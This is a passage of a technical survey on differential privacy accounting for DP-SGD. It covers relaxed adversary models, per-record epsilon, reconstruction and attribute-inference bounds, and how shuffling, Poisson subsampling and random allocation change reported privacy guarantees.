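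No single test is best for both signs. The adversary therefore uses a generalised likelihood ratio test, which estimates the missing quantity from the output and then treats the estimate as correct. In this case, that means guessing that the record was present whenever the output is far from zero in either direction. Write z(α) for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At a false positive rate of α, the detection rates are

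Φ(μ − z(α)) for the standard adversary, and Φ(μ − z(α/2)) + Φ(−μ − z(α/2)) without the sign.

The earlier run of 100 full-batch steps has μ = 1. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the standard adversary detects the record 9.2 percent of the time and the weaker one 5.8 percent. The weaker adversary could also guess that the sign is positive. It would then detect the record 9.2 percent of the time if the guess was right and 0.04 percent if it was wrong, for an average of 4.6 percent. Guessing is worse on average, but a record whose sign is guessed correctly gets no protection from the adversary not knowing the sign.

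The missing sign matters little when ε is large. The adversary can run the standard test once for each sign and guess that the record was present if either test does. This at most doubles the false positives and never lowers the detection rate, so at the same δ, ε can fall by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. In the 100-step run it falls from 4.38 to 3.69, and an ε of 8 could not fall below 7.3. By the same argument, if the adversary has narrowed the record down to k candidates with equally long gradients, ε falls by at most ln k, which is 2.3 for ten candidates.

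Kaissis and colleagues report a larger relative drop in ε, from 0.95 to 0.37, for μ = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁴. But the exact conversion at this δ gives a drop from 1.70 to about 1.03. Their figures fit a δ of about 0.008.

The restriction has a much greater effect if the output has many coordinates and the adversary does not know in which direction the record shifts it. The adversary can then use only the output's length. In units of the noise variance, the record adds about μ² to a squared length whose standard deviation is about √(2d), where d is the number of coordinates. The problem therefore resembles the Gaussian one with μ²/√(2d) in place of μ. With a million coordinates, μ = 10, which gives no privacy against the standard adversary, is replaced by about 0.07.

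Almost all of this improvement disappears if the adversary has the record, because anyone with the record and the current model can compute the gradient. In membership inference, the adversary usually does have the record. *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) defines a formal game in which the adversary constructs the rest of the dataset and the trainer may add a record that the adversary has never seen. The paper motivates this game with a hospital whose data never leave the building, but an attacker there would be more likely to have one patient's record and lack all the others, which is nearly the reverse of what the game assumes.

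They also measured what a trainer could gain by relying on this restriction. They trained models to a standard guarantee, then retrained them with less noise so that the weaker adversary's error rates matched the original guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with a nominal ε of 1, accuracy rose from 67 to 81 percent. The gains were only two percentage points on a language task with the same ε and on ImageNet with a nominal ε of 10. The retrained models have a higher standard ε than the nominal one, and only the guarantee at this higher ε holds if the adversary obtains the missing record. Kaissis and colleagues prove that extra information cannot weaken privacy further.

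### An adversary who does not know the other records

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, consider an attacker closer to the one in the hospital example. Suppose that a pool X contains 2n records, and the trainer picks a random half of them as the dataset D. The attacker knows the pool and the training algorithm, but not which half the trainer picked. A pool might be all the customers of an insurer. The algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-practical membership privacy for this pool if, for every record x in it and every set S of outputs,

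Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] + δ,

and the same holds with "x ∈ D" and "x ∉ D" exchanged. The probabilities include the random choice of D as well as the algorithm's own randomness.

With δ = 0, an attacker who guesses whether x was in the data is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). Ordinary differential privacy gives the same formula for the standard adversary. Lowy and colleagues found pools for which an algorithm with an ordinary ε of 7.5 has a practical ε of 0.1. The limit is above 99.9 percent at ε = 7.5 and 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1.

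They give two reasons why this can happen. First, the standard adversary compares the outputs of two known datasets, while the practical attacker has to compare averages over many possible datasets, and averaging reduces the difference. (Audits of DP-SGD show a related effect when other records' gradients add variation to the attacker's score.) Second, the pool may contain no records as revealing as those in the worst case.

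One simulation by Lowy and colleagues separates the effect of the data from that of the attacker's uncertainty. It uses the exponential mechanism, which picks one of several possible answers at random and favours those with a low loss. For a pool of 12 ordinary records, the worst-case ε was about 28.5. Considering only datasets from this pool lowered it to 5, and accounting for the attacker's uncertainty lowered it further to 2.14. Most of the drop therefore came from the data. They call the final value meaningful, but it still allows an attacker to be right 89 percent of the time.

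The attacker's uncertainty about the data mattered much more in a simulation with two extreme outliers in the pool. A standard adversary who knows that an outlier is in the dataset can allow for it and still detect the tested record. The practical attacker doesn't know whether the outlier is there, so the outlier's possible effect on the output hides the tested record's effect. An algorithm with an ordinary ε of 10 had a practical ε of about 0.12 in this simulation, which limits the attacker's accuracy to 53 percent.

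This could plausibly explain why many practical attacks fail at large ε, but Lowy and colleagues have not shown that it does so for attacks on neural networks. They analyse the exponential mechanism and a single release with Gaussian noise, and their simulations of the exponential mechanism used only six training records because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of records. An adversary who can see the updates in DP-SGD observes thousands of them, which may reveal so much about the other records that little uncertainty remains by the end of training.

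### How long the uncertainty lasts

A guarantee that depends on the attacker's ignorance can allow algorithms that most people would not call private. Lowy and colleagues describe this flaw in an earlier definition, distributional differential privacy, which compares the real output with what a simulator could produce from the data without the tested record. Suppose each record is a 0 or a 1 and the total is always even. The simulator can then work out the missing record from the others, so an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset counts as perfectly private.

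Practical membership privacy rules out this example but does not imply differential privacy. Lowy and colleagues construct an algorithm for six training records with a practical ε below 0.08 but no finite ordinary ε. If an attacker later learns some of the other records, nothing limits how much this algorithm can reveal. Lowy and colleagues therefore recommend using the definition to interpret an ordinary ε, not to replace it.

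The trainer also has to judge what attackers know, including attackers who appear years later, because nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. A data breach may expose most of the other records, or a second model may reveal who was in the pool. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's uncertainty may shrink as more information comes out, which also prevents the guarantee from composing as ordinary differential privacy does. Kaissis and colleagues suggested in 2022 that trainers state a probability that the adversary lacks the data, but someone would have to estimate that probability, and data about future attackers are hard to get.

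### The ε of one record in one dataset

A trainer can benefit from data that is not worst-case without guessing what the adversary knows. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) defines privacy for a fixed dataset D and tested record x by comparing the algorithm's outputs on D and on D with x added, so each record gets its own ε. The adversary may still know both datasets completely and see every update, and loses only the ability to choose the datasets.

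For DP-SGD, the calculation uses the actual length of the record's clipped gradient at each step instead of assuming that it equals C. With full batches and known gradient lengths ‖g₁‖, …, ‖g_T‖, the record has

μ = √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_T‖²)/(σC).

Suppose that in the 100-step run, the record's gradient has length C for the first 20 steps and C/10 for the other 80, because the model has learned the record by then. Then μ is 0.46 instead of 1, and ε is about 1.8 instead of 4.38.

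Nobody knows the gradient lengths before training, because they depend on the intermediate models, which depend on the noise. A different run might have kept the gradients long, and a proof has to cover such runs even if almost every run gives short gradients.

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, avoid this problem by changing the algorithm. The trainer sets a privacy budget, measures each record's privacy loss at every step, and stops using a record before its total loss exceeds the budget. In full-batch training, a step's Rényi loss is proportional to the square of the gradient's length. A budget that covers 100 steps with gradients of the full length C would therefore let a record with gradients of length C/2 take part in 400 steps. The complete algorithm satisfies an ordinary Rényi guarantee, whatever the gradients are. *S-BDT* (2023) applies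 the same kind of filter to boosted decision trees.

The filter allows longer training or less noise for a given privacy guarantee, but everyone still gets the same guarantee. It also hinders learning, because records with large gradients use up their privacy budget first, and these are often the ones the model has yet to learn.

### How many records have a much smaller ε

In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) left training unchanged and calculated an ε for each record from the intermediate models of one run. Computing every record's gradient at every step would take too much computation, so they updated the gradient lengths three times per epoch. In a test on 1,000 records, such estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact values.

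Individual values of ε on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, the worst-case bound. The table gives the distribution for two datasets at δ = 10⁻⁵ and the share of records that reach the worst case.

| Data | 10th percentile | 30th percentile | Median | 70th percentile | 90th percentile | At the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 4.89 | 6.73 | 7.69 | 7.82 | About 35% |
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.68 | About 3% |

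Nearly all records have some extra protection on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the median ε is only about 14 percent below the worst case, and a tenth of the records have an ε of 2.7 or less. Gradients stay large on hard tasks, so individual accounting helps least on the tasks where private training is already most difficult.

Records that the model fits badly also have the weakest privacy, which an average over all records would not show. The correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final loss exceeded 0.9 on all the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44 percent higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. For a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35 percent higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

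These values describe a single run and formally mean less than an ordinary ε. Yu and colleagues define privacy for a fixed sequence of intermediate models. Because the noise is continuous, any exact sequence has probability zero, so an inequality that compares only such probabilities is trivially true. In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that the guarantee would hold if the intermediate models were fixed, but in DP-SGD they are random.

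### Averaging over possible runs

Thudi and colleagues proved a composition theorem for ordinary DP-SGD that accounts for this randomness. Standard Rényi composition adds up the largest privacy loss that any intermediate model could cause at each step. Their theorem instead averages an exponential of the privacy loss over the models that training tends to reach, so runs with high loss count for much more than runs with low loss. A small exponent gives rare high-loss runs less weight but requires Rényi divergences of very high order, which makes the bound useless for long training. Thudi and colleagues set the exponent to three times the number of steps, which at most doubles the order.

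They applied this to small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a standard ε of 10. For some records, the individual ε was less than a tenth of that. Most of the improvement came late in training, and correctly classified records had better privacy than misclassified ones. In the first few steps, their bound was worse than the standard one, so a record whose gradients stay large gains nothing from their analysis.

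In ordinary DP-SGD, a record is protected only indirectly by other records having similar gradients, although the title suggests that this similarity itself makes the record safe. The trainer adds up the gradients, so the record shifts the sum by its own gradient, however similar the others are. Similar records help because training on them also makes the model fit this one better, which shortens its gradient.

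The theorem gives a true upper bound, but the reported values are estimates of that bound from about ten training runs per setting. Thudi and colleagues found narrow confidence intervals and used a sample-size formula to justify the small number of runs. Rearranging the inequality in their proof gives an exponent with the opposite sign, so the corrected formula could require an extremely large number of runs. Ten runs may easily miss a rare run that would dominate an exponential average. The results are good evidence that many records leak less in typical runs, but they do not guarantee a particular ε for any individual record.

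A per-instance guarantee also does not cover an adversary who can plant records. The guarantee for a record x holds for a particular dataset D, and planted records could keep the gradient of x large by making the model misclassify x. Thudi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to adversaries without enough control over the training data.

### Why publishing individual values can leak

A record's ε depends on the rest of the dataset. If the record of a patient with a rare disease has short gradients only because the dataset includes a very similar patient, publishing the record's low ε would suggest that the similar patient is in the dataset. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) notes that publishing such values directly would defeat the purpose of private training. It develops a way to release them privately, but for a different training method, which adds noise to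 the loss function.

Yu and colleagues suggest telling each person only the ε of their own record. They prove that this does not weaken the guarantee for anyone else, because the value depends only on that person's record and on intermediate models that are already assumed public in the standard bound. A trainer who relies on hiding the intermediate models for extra protection cannot rely on this argument alone, since each disclosed ε reveals something about those models.

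Statistics about the whole dataset are easier to release. Under a separate privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1, Yu and colleagues published the mean and several percentiles with an average error of about 1 percent. For MNIST, the noisy median was 0.436, compared with a true median of 0.431.

Using per-record ε values to change the training can also leak information. A trainer might calculate every record's ε in a trial run, drop the most exposed records, and then train the model for release. Thudi and colleagues point out that the released model then depends on the data through the choice of records as well as through the updates. The original proof does not cover that choice. Feldman and Zrnic's filter is safe because its proof accounts for the removals.

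### Reconstructing a record

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) changes the adversary's goal but keeps the standard adversary's access. The adversary must pick the one unknown record from a list of n equally likely candidates. For example, if the record is a photograph of a car whose number plate has four unknown digits, there are 10,000 candidates.

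The adversary's chance of success is at most the best detection rate that any membership test can reach at a false positive rate of 1/n. If the trainer leaves the record out, the adversary still picks one of the n candidates, so the probabilities of picking each one average 1/n. Adding a candidate to the data can raise the probability of picking it only as far as the trade-off function allows. Averaging over the candidates gives the bound, because the best detection rate is a concave function of the false positive rate.

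With full batches, the bound is Φ(μ − z(1/n)), the same formula as for detecting membership. The table compares it with Φ(μ/2), the best possible success rate for guessing membership when the record is equally likely to be in or out.

| Adversary's task | Chance of a blind guess | At most, for ε = 4.38 (μ = 1) | At most, for ε = 10 (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the record was in the data | 50% | 69% | 84% |
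| Pick from 10 candidates | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| Pick from 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% |
| Pick from 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Pick from 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.3% |

An ε of 10 gives weak protection against membership inference, but an adversary with a million candidates would still fail at least 99.7 percent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the application. For the number plate, a 4.3 percent success rate is low, but it is 430 times better than a blind guess.

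These numbers come from the ordinary trade-off function at very low false positive rates, so they require no new assumption about the algorithm or the dataset. They do require an assumption about n, which falls as the adversary learns more about the record. But a trainer can still calculate the bound for every n in advance, then look up the bound for a smaller n if the adversary turns out to have a shorter list.

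Hayes and colleagues tested the bound by fine-tuning the last layer of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their attack subtracts the known gradients from each update, takes the inner product of the remainder with each candidate's gradient, and picks the candidate with the highest total across all updates. With ten candidates, its success rate was close to the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The models' accuracy was 62 percent at ε = 1, 89 percent at ε = 10 and 91 percent at ε = 100, so a trainer worried only about reconstruction could gain 27 percentage points of accuracy by moving from ε = 1 to ε = 10.

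The same ε can allow quite different rates of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues varied the sampling rate over 100 steps and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4. With ten candidates, the upper bound on the reconstruction rate was about 0.20 at a sampling rate of 0.01 and 0.35 at 0.99. Their attack reached about 0.15 and 0.32. Success at picking from ten candidates depends on the adversary's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10 percent, not on the rare outputs that determine ε. Subsampling changes how these two parts of the trade-off function compare. Someone who cares about reconstruction should therefore calculate the bound directly instead of inferring it from ε.

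An adversary with no list of candidates does much worse. Hayes and colleagues also tried to recover whole images from the noisy gradients, knowing only the images' size and the range of pixel values. The attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An earlier attack that used only the final model failed at any reasonable privacy setting. But these results are for particular attacks, and the proved lower bound on reconstruction error was far below the error measured.

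### Inferring one attribute

An attacker may know most of a record and want one sensitive detail, such as a person's age or whether they bought a particular product. If the detail has only two possible values (n = 2), the reconstruction bound is weak. At μ = 1 it is 84 percent, compared with 69 percent for membership, because changing the detail amounts to replacing the record, which can move the gradient sum twice as far as adding a record.

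*Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) puts membership and attribute inference into one framework. In both cases, a secret determines which of several records the trainer uses, and the adversary sees all the updates and tries to guess the secret. In the paper's version of membership inference, the adversary guesses which of two records was in the data, so it corresponds to replacing a record. The paper measures the adversary's advantage over someone who guesses from prior knowledge alone, so correctly guessing an attribute that anyone could have predicted without the model does not count as an advantage.

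No bound for attribute inference can improve on the one for membership inference without some assumption about the gradients. For example, a loss could give a record a gradient of length C in one direction for one value of the attribute and in the opposite direction for the other. Learning the attribute would then be exactly as easy as telling the two most different records apart.

Their solution is to measure the gradients during training. For each record in a batch, the trainer substitutes every possible value of the attribute and finds the largest distance between the resulting clipped gradients. Let R_t be the largest such distance in the batch at step t. For two equally likely values, the attacker's success rate is then at most about

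Φ(q · √(R₁² + … + R_T²)/(2σC)).

For membership, R_t equals its maximum, 2C, at every step. If changing the attribute hardly changes the gradient, the attribute bound is much lower.

Cherubin and colleagues trained small networks on Adult, a set of census records with age as the sensitive attribute, and on a version of Purchase with one purchase as the sensitive attribute. The success rates below assume that all secrets are equally likely, and the detection rates are for a false positive rate of at most 10 percent.

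| Data | Success, membership | Success, attribute | Detection, membership | Detection, attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 56% | 53% | 20% | 16% |
| Purchase | 57% | 51% | 23% | 11% |

One purchase among 600 has little effect on the gradient, so the model reveals almost nothing about it. On Adult, where the task is to predict income, age matters more and the difference is smaller. An attribute that strongly affects the prediction may therefore get little extra protection. The experiments also do not show how well a large ε protects attributes, because the models already had strong ordinary guarantees. On Adult, a membership success rate of 55 percent corresponded to an ε of only about 0.5.

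At these settings, the formula is an approximation rather than a strict bound, because it replaces the distribution that subsampling produces with a single Gaussian. For Adult after 20 epochs, the proof only limits the resulting error in the advantage to about 0.6, when the advantage itself is about 0.1. For membership, Cherubin and colleagues compared the formula with a numerical accountant and found errors of at most 0.01 for σ ≥ 1 and up to 50 epochs. They had no such accountant for attributes, so the attribute figures rely on the approximation being equally good there.

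Like an individual ε, the attribute bound depends on the data, so publishing it can reveal whose records were included. A single unusual record may determine the largest distance in a batch, so a change in the published bound could expose that record's presence. Cherubin and colleagues consider publication safe if only the attribute is secret, because the calculation covers every possible value of the attribute and does not depend on the true one. If membership is also sensitive, they advise the trainer to keep the bound private.

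## How batches are formed and what the adversary knows about their order

The standard adversary knows nearly everything about a training run, but ordinary accounting assumes it doesn't know which batches contained the tested record. In Abadi and colleagues' 10,000-step example, this secrecy lowers μ from 25 to about 0.25. The size of the reduction depends on how the trainer forms the batches.

Many trainers shuffle their data but report the ε for Poisson subsampling, and the true ε of their runs can be several times larger than the one they report. In contrast, hiding the intermediate models or limiting the adversary's knowledge can only make the true leakage smaller than the reported ε.

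### Four schemes over one epoch

Suppose an epoch has T steps and uses each record about once. Shuffling works with a fixed number of records, so the comparison below uses neighbouring datasets in which a blank, whose gradient is always zero, replaces the tested record. Distances are in units of the clipping threshold C, and the adversary gets one number per step.

If the batches come in a fixed, public order, only the number from the record's own batch matters. The adversary has to tell

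N(0, σ²) from N(1, σ²),

so μ = 1/σ and there is no amplification. (For convex losses, hiding the intermediate models can provide some even in a fixed cyclic order.)

Under Poisson subsampling with q = 1/T, the adversary gets T independent numbers and has to tell whether each comes from

N(0, σ²) or (1 − 1/T) · N(0, σ²) + (1/T) · N(1, σ²).

Random allocation puts the record in exactly one batch, chosen at random. Let eₜ be a list of T numbers with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and let N(m, σ²I) stand for T independent normal numbers with variance σ² and the means listed in m. The adversary then has to tell

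N(0, σ²I) from (1/T) · Σₜ N(eₜ, σ²I).

For shuffling, nobody has proved which pair of datasets is the worst. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, constructed a very bad one, for which the adversary has to tell

(1/T) · Σₜ N(eₜ, σ²I) from (1/T) · Σₜ N(2eₜ, σ²I).

In their construction, the tested record has gradient 1 and every other record has gradient −1. A batch of b ordinary records sums to −b. The batch with the tested record sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if the blank replaces that record. In both cases this batch has a higher sum than the others, so when the noise is low, the adversary can find it and the shuffled order no longer hides anything. Telling a sum that is higher by 1 from one that is higher by 2 is then exactly as easy as telling 0 from 1 in a known position.

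The trick works only if every batch has the same size. Under random allocation or Poisson subsampling, a blank changes nothing that the adversary can see, because the other records are assigned to batches independently and the batch sizes vary.

The table compares the schemes for T = 100, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The figure for Poisson subsampling and the lower one for shuffling come from *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024). The other figures follow from the pairs above.

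| Scheme | Without the record | With the record | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known order | Noise | A shift of 1 at a known step | 4.38 |
| Shuffling | A shift of 1 at a random step | A shift of 2 at a random step | 4.01 to 4.38 |
| Poisson subsampling | Noise | A shift of 1 at each step with probability 1/100 | 0.73 |
| Random allocation | Noise | A shift of 1 at one random step | About 0.6 |

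Shuffling can't give weaker privacy than a known order, since an adversary who knows the order can always ignore it. But here it lowers ε by at most 0.37, while Poisson subsampling lowers it by 3.65. Shuffling helps more when there is more noise, because the shifted batch is harder to find. At σ = 1.5, ε is about 2.75 for a known order, at least 1.44 for shuffling as measured by Annamalai and colleagues, and 0.30 for Poisson subsampling.

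The ranking also depends on the trainer's target ε. Poisson subsampling can put a record in several batches, which is rare but reveals a lot about it. Chua and colleagues prove that, for any σ and T, Poisson subsampling gives a smaller δ than batching in a known order when ε is small, and a larger δ when ε is large enough. A trainer who wants only a weak guarantee may therefore need less noise with shuffling.

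### Shuffled training with a Poisson figure

Poisson subsampling is inconvenient for large-scale training because it needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. It also produces batches of different sizes, while Google's TPU chips require inputs of a fixed shape and some software recompiles the program whenever the shape changes. Abadi and colleagues said in 2016 that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Most later implementations did the same, but Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training, offers real Poisson subsampling.

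The error in the reported figure depends mainly on σ. Chua and colleagues calculated the following values for one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| σ | Poisson subsampling | Shuffling | Known order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.994 | 10.997 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 | About 3.6 |

The last figure in the second row comes from the Gaussian formula. At σ = 0.5, shuffling the order adds almost no privacy, and a model reported as having an ε of 1.96 would actually have an ε of 11.

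*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the lower bound to several epochs. If the trainer shuffles once and keeps the order, the record is in the same position in each of E epochs. The adversary can then average over the epochs, which replaces σ with σ/√E in the pair above. If the trainer reshuffles every epoch, the one-epoch pairs compose like separate runs.

They then asked which scheme gives the more accurate model when the privacy accounting is correct. They trained networks on about 46 million online advertising records to predict clicks, with ε = 5 and expected batch sizes from 1,024 to 262,144. With the same σ, shuffling and Poisson subsampling gave almost equally accurate models. But for the same ε, shuffling needed more noise and gave less accurate models, even though the lower bound probably understated the noise it needed. When they varied ε at a batch size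 of 65,536, shuffling was slightly better at high values of ε, as the crossover between the two schemes would suggest.

To run Poisson subsampling at this scale, they assigned records to batches in parallel before training. They padded small batches with records of zero weight and cut large ones down to a maximum size. They set the maximum high enough that batches very rarely exceeded it, and added a small amount to δ to cover the cases where one did.

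### Audits of shuffled training

These lower bounds apply to sums of numbers chosen for theoretical analysis. Annamalai and colleagues checked whether published settings were also affected, using 101 combinations of σ, steps and epochs from two papers on training private image classifiers and language models. One paper states that the training data were shuffled and reports the Poisson ε. The other does not mention shuffling, but its code uses a data loader that shuffles by default. In about two-thirds of the settings, the audited ε was substantially higher than the Poisson ε. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

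| Data | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Poisson ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| PersonaChat (text) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

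The claim that shuffling can make a guarantee four times too optimistic comes from the largest ratio, 4.25 for MNLI. The audit used the direct formula with ten million observations, so the figures don't depend on a Gaussian assumption. However, it chose the threshold on the same scores that it reported, which could explain the 2 percent excess on CIFAR-10 but hardly a threefold one.

The audit behind this table used the construction in which every record except one has gradient −1, rather than a neural network. It therefore needs an adversary who sees every noisy update and controls the gradient of every record in the dataset. An adversary this strong is enough to refute the published ε, but the audit does not show that anyone could attack the published models four times as effectively as their trainers believed.

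To see how much of this power the attack needs, Annamalai and colleagues also trained real networks on datasets of 10,000 records. They compared three adversaries that saw every update but controlled different numbers of gradients. The strongest again chose all of them. The middle one chose the tested record's gradient and, in each of the other batches, one gradient pointing the opposite way. The weakest chose only the tested record's gradient, the set-up that gave near-tight audits under Poisson subsampling. The results below are for a small network trained on images of clothing in batches of 100.

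| Poisson ε | Only the tested record's gradient | One gradient per batch | Every gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 2 | Below 2 | 4.66 | 5.18 |
| 4 | Below 4 | 5.78 | 6.43 |

The middle adversary does nearly as well as the strongest because the extra gradients mark every batch except the one with the tested record or the blank, so the adversary can again find the right batch. A single gradient in each batch of 100 barely affects the model, so this attack would not ruin the training. The attack is weaker with larger batches. With 1,000 records per batch and a Poisson ε of 1, the audit of the same network reached only 0.96. The researchers suspect that the other gradients interfere with the score and that far more observations would reveal a gap.

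Without markers, the adversary has to detect one shift in pure noise. An adversary faces the same problem under random allocation, where ε is close to the Poisson value, so theory predicts the weakest adversary's failure. There is no evidence that shuffling leaks more than the Poisson value to an adversary who can plant only one record.

Two common variations on shuffling are worse for privacy. Some programs shuffle only within a buffer, because the whole dataset does not fit in memory. The tested record can then appear only in the first few batches, so the adversary has fewer batches to check. Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues found batching before shuffling in about 290 public code files for non-private training, 2.6 percent of those they searched. They had no evidence that any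 private training used it.

| Poisson ε | Full shuffling | Shuffling within 1,000 of 10,000 records | Shuffling whole batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

The claim that guarantees can be ten times too optimistic comes from shuffling whole batches. The attack requires control of every gradient. The adversary sets the gradient to 1 for every record in the tested record's batch and to −1 for all other records, so this batch sums to about b and the others to −b. Even heavy noise cannot hide this difference, so the leakage is the same as if the adversary knew the order. An adversary who controls fewer gradients could not distinguish whole-batch shuffling from proper shuffling. The results for shuffling within a buffer used the middle adversary, with one marker per batch, and the largest excess over the Poisson figure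 was about sixfold.

### The open problem of an upper bound for shuffling

A trainer who shuffles can always report the ε for a known order as a valid guarantee. That ε is nearly exact when there is little noise, as in the runs of Ertan and van Dijk at their noise threshold.

With more noise, the true ε of shuffling is very uncertain. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 1.3, it could be anywhere between 0.26 and about 3.6. Chua and colleagues found that, in many of the settings they tried, general theorems on amplification by shuffling did not improve on the bound for a known order.

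The lower end of the range may well be the right answer. Annamalai and colleagues ran up to a billion trials of the best possible test on the construction with gradients of 1 and −1, and the estimates that converged matched the calculated lower bounds. But the test used the same pair of datasets as the calculation, so it confirms the arithmetic but cannot rule out a worse pair. Proving that no worse pair exists is difficult because the batches depend on one another. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that the reduction it uses for random allocation fails for shuffling. There is no tight analysis of shuffling within a buffer.

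### Computing ε for random allocation

Random allocation keeps much of what trainers like about shuffling. In the version called balls-and-bins sampling, each record goes to exactly one batch per epoch, whereas Poisson subsampling leaves out about 37 percent of the records in any one epoch. The batch sizes still vary, but the worst pair is known.

Until recently, computing ε from that pair was hard. The record can be in only one of the T batches, so the steps are not independent and their privacy losses cannot simply be added. Researchers therefore initially estimated δ by simulation, drawing many outputs from the pair, computing the likelihood ratio of each, and averaging. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026) point out in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* that simulation for δ = 10⁻⁸ takes 100,000 times as much computation as for 10⁻³. Simulation also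 gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, unless the trainer sometimes refuses to release the model.

The faster methods start from the likelihood ratio for one epoch,

L = (1/T) · Σₜ exp((2xₜ − 1)/(2σ²)),

where x₁, …, x_T are the numbers that the adversary sees. Under Poisson subsampling the ratio is a product, so accountants add up logarithms. Here it is an average of independent terms, so an accountant can add up the terms themselves. The difficulty is that they range over many orders of magnitude, which a uniform grid handles badly. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* solves this with a grid whose spacing doubles at every power of two. It gives the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which the trainer can then compose over many epochs. In one example the sharper calculation also lowered the proved ε from 0.985 to 0.92 with the same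 noise.

Some training methods correlate the noise between steps so that part of it cancels out later, which improves accuracy. The average above is then no longer a sum of independent terms. Schuchardt and Kalinin also give a deterministic calculation for this case, which is fast when the correlation extends over only a few steps. They show that the general case is at least as hard as counting cliques in a network, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

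### Why less randomness can give more privacy

It may seem odd that random allocation has a lower ε than Poisson subsampling in the example, since it is the less random of the two. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, explain this by looking at what determines the privacy loss when the noise is low. Suppose that a record takes part in K of the T steps. As σ approaches zero, the privacy loss is close to

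K/(2σ²) + √K · Z/σ + ln p,

where Z is a standard normal number and p is the probability of the particular set of steps that the record joined. The first term is by far the largest. Poisson subsampling lets K vary, so an unlucky record can have a much larger loss than average. For example, a record that joins 10 batches on average will join 26 or more in about 2 runs out of 100,000, which is often enough to matter at δ = 10⁻⁵.

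The best scheme therefore fixes K. The middle term then has the same distribution under every scheme, and only ln p can be improved. ln p is lowest when the trainer chooses uniformly among all possible sets of K steps. This random allocation over the whole run beats the more rigid rule of choosing one step in each epoch. Randomness helps, but much less than preventing records from taking part too often.

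Dong and Özgür prove that random allocation is optimal in the limits of very low and very high noise, among schemes that choose each record's steps independently and have the same average number of steps per record. At high noise, its advantage over Poisson subsampling disappears. They computed ε by simulation for the noise levels in between. Across more than 60 training configurations, random allocation needed up to 9.6 percent less noise for the same guarantee, with the largest reductions at low noise. These reductions are useful but small compared with the error of reporting the Poisson figure for shuffled data.

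### Where the Poisson figure is safe for random allocation

Since the two schemes are so close, a trainer might use random allocation and report the Poisson ε. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) shows that whether this is valid depends on which part of the privacy curve the calculation uses.

A Rényi accountant that uses whole-number orders of 2 and above can keep its Poisson figures for detecting a record's presence. At these orders, the Rényi divergence depends on how often independent copies of the record's schedule would land in the same step. A copy that uses one step is less likely to use the others, so large overlaps are rarer than under Poisson subsampling. For orders below 1.5, the divergence exceeds the Poisson figure when the number of steps is large.

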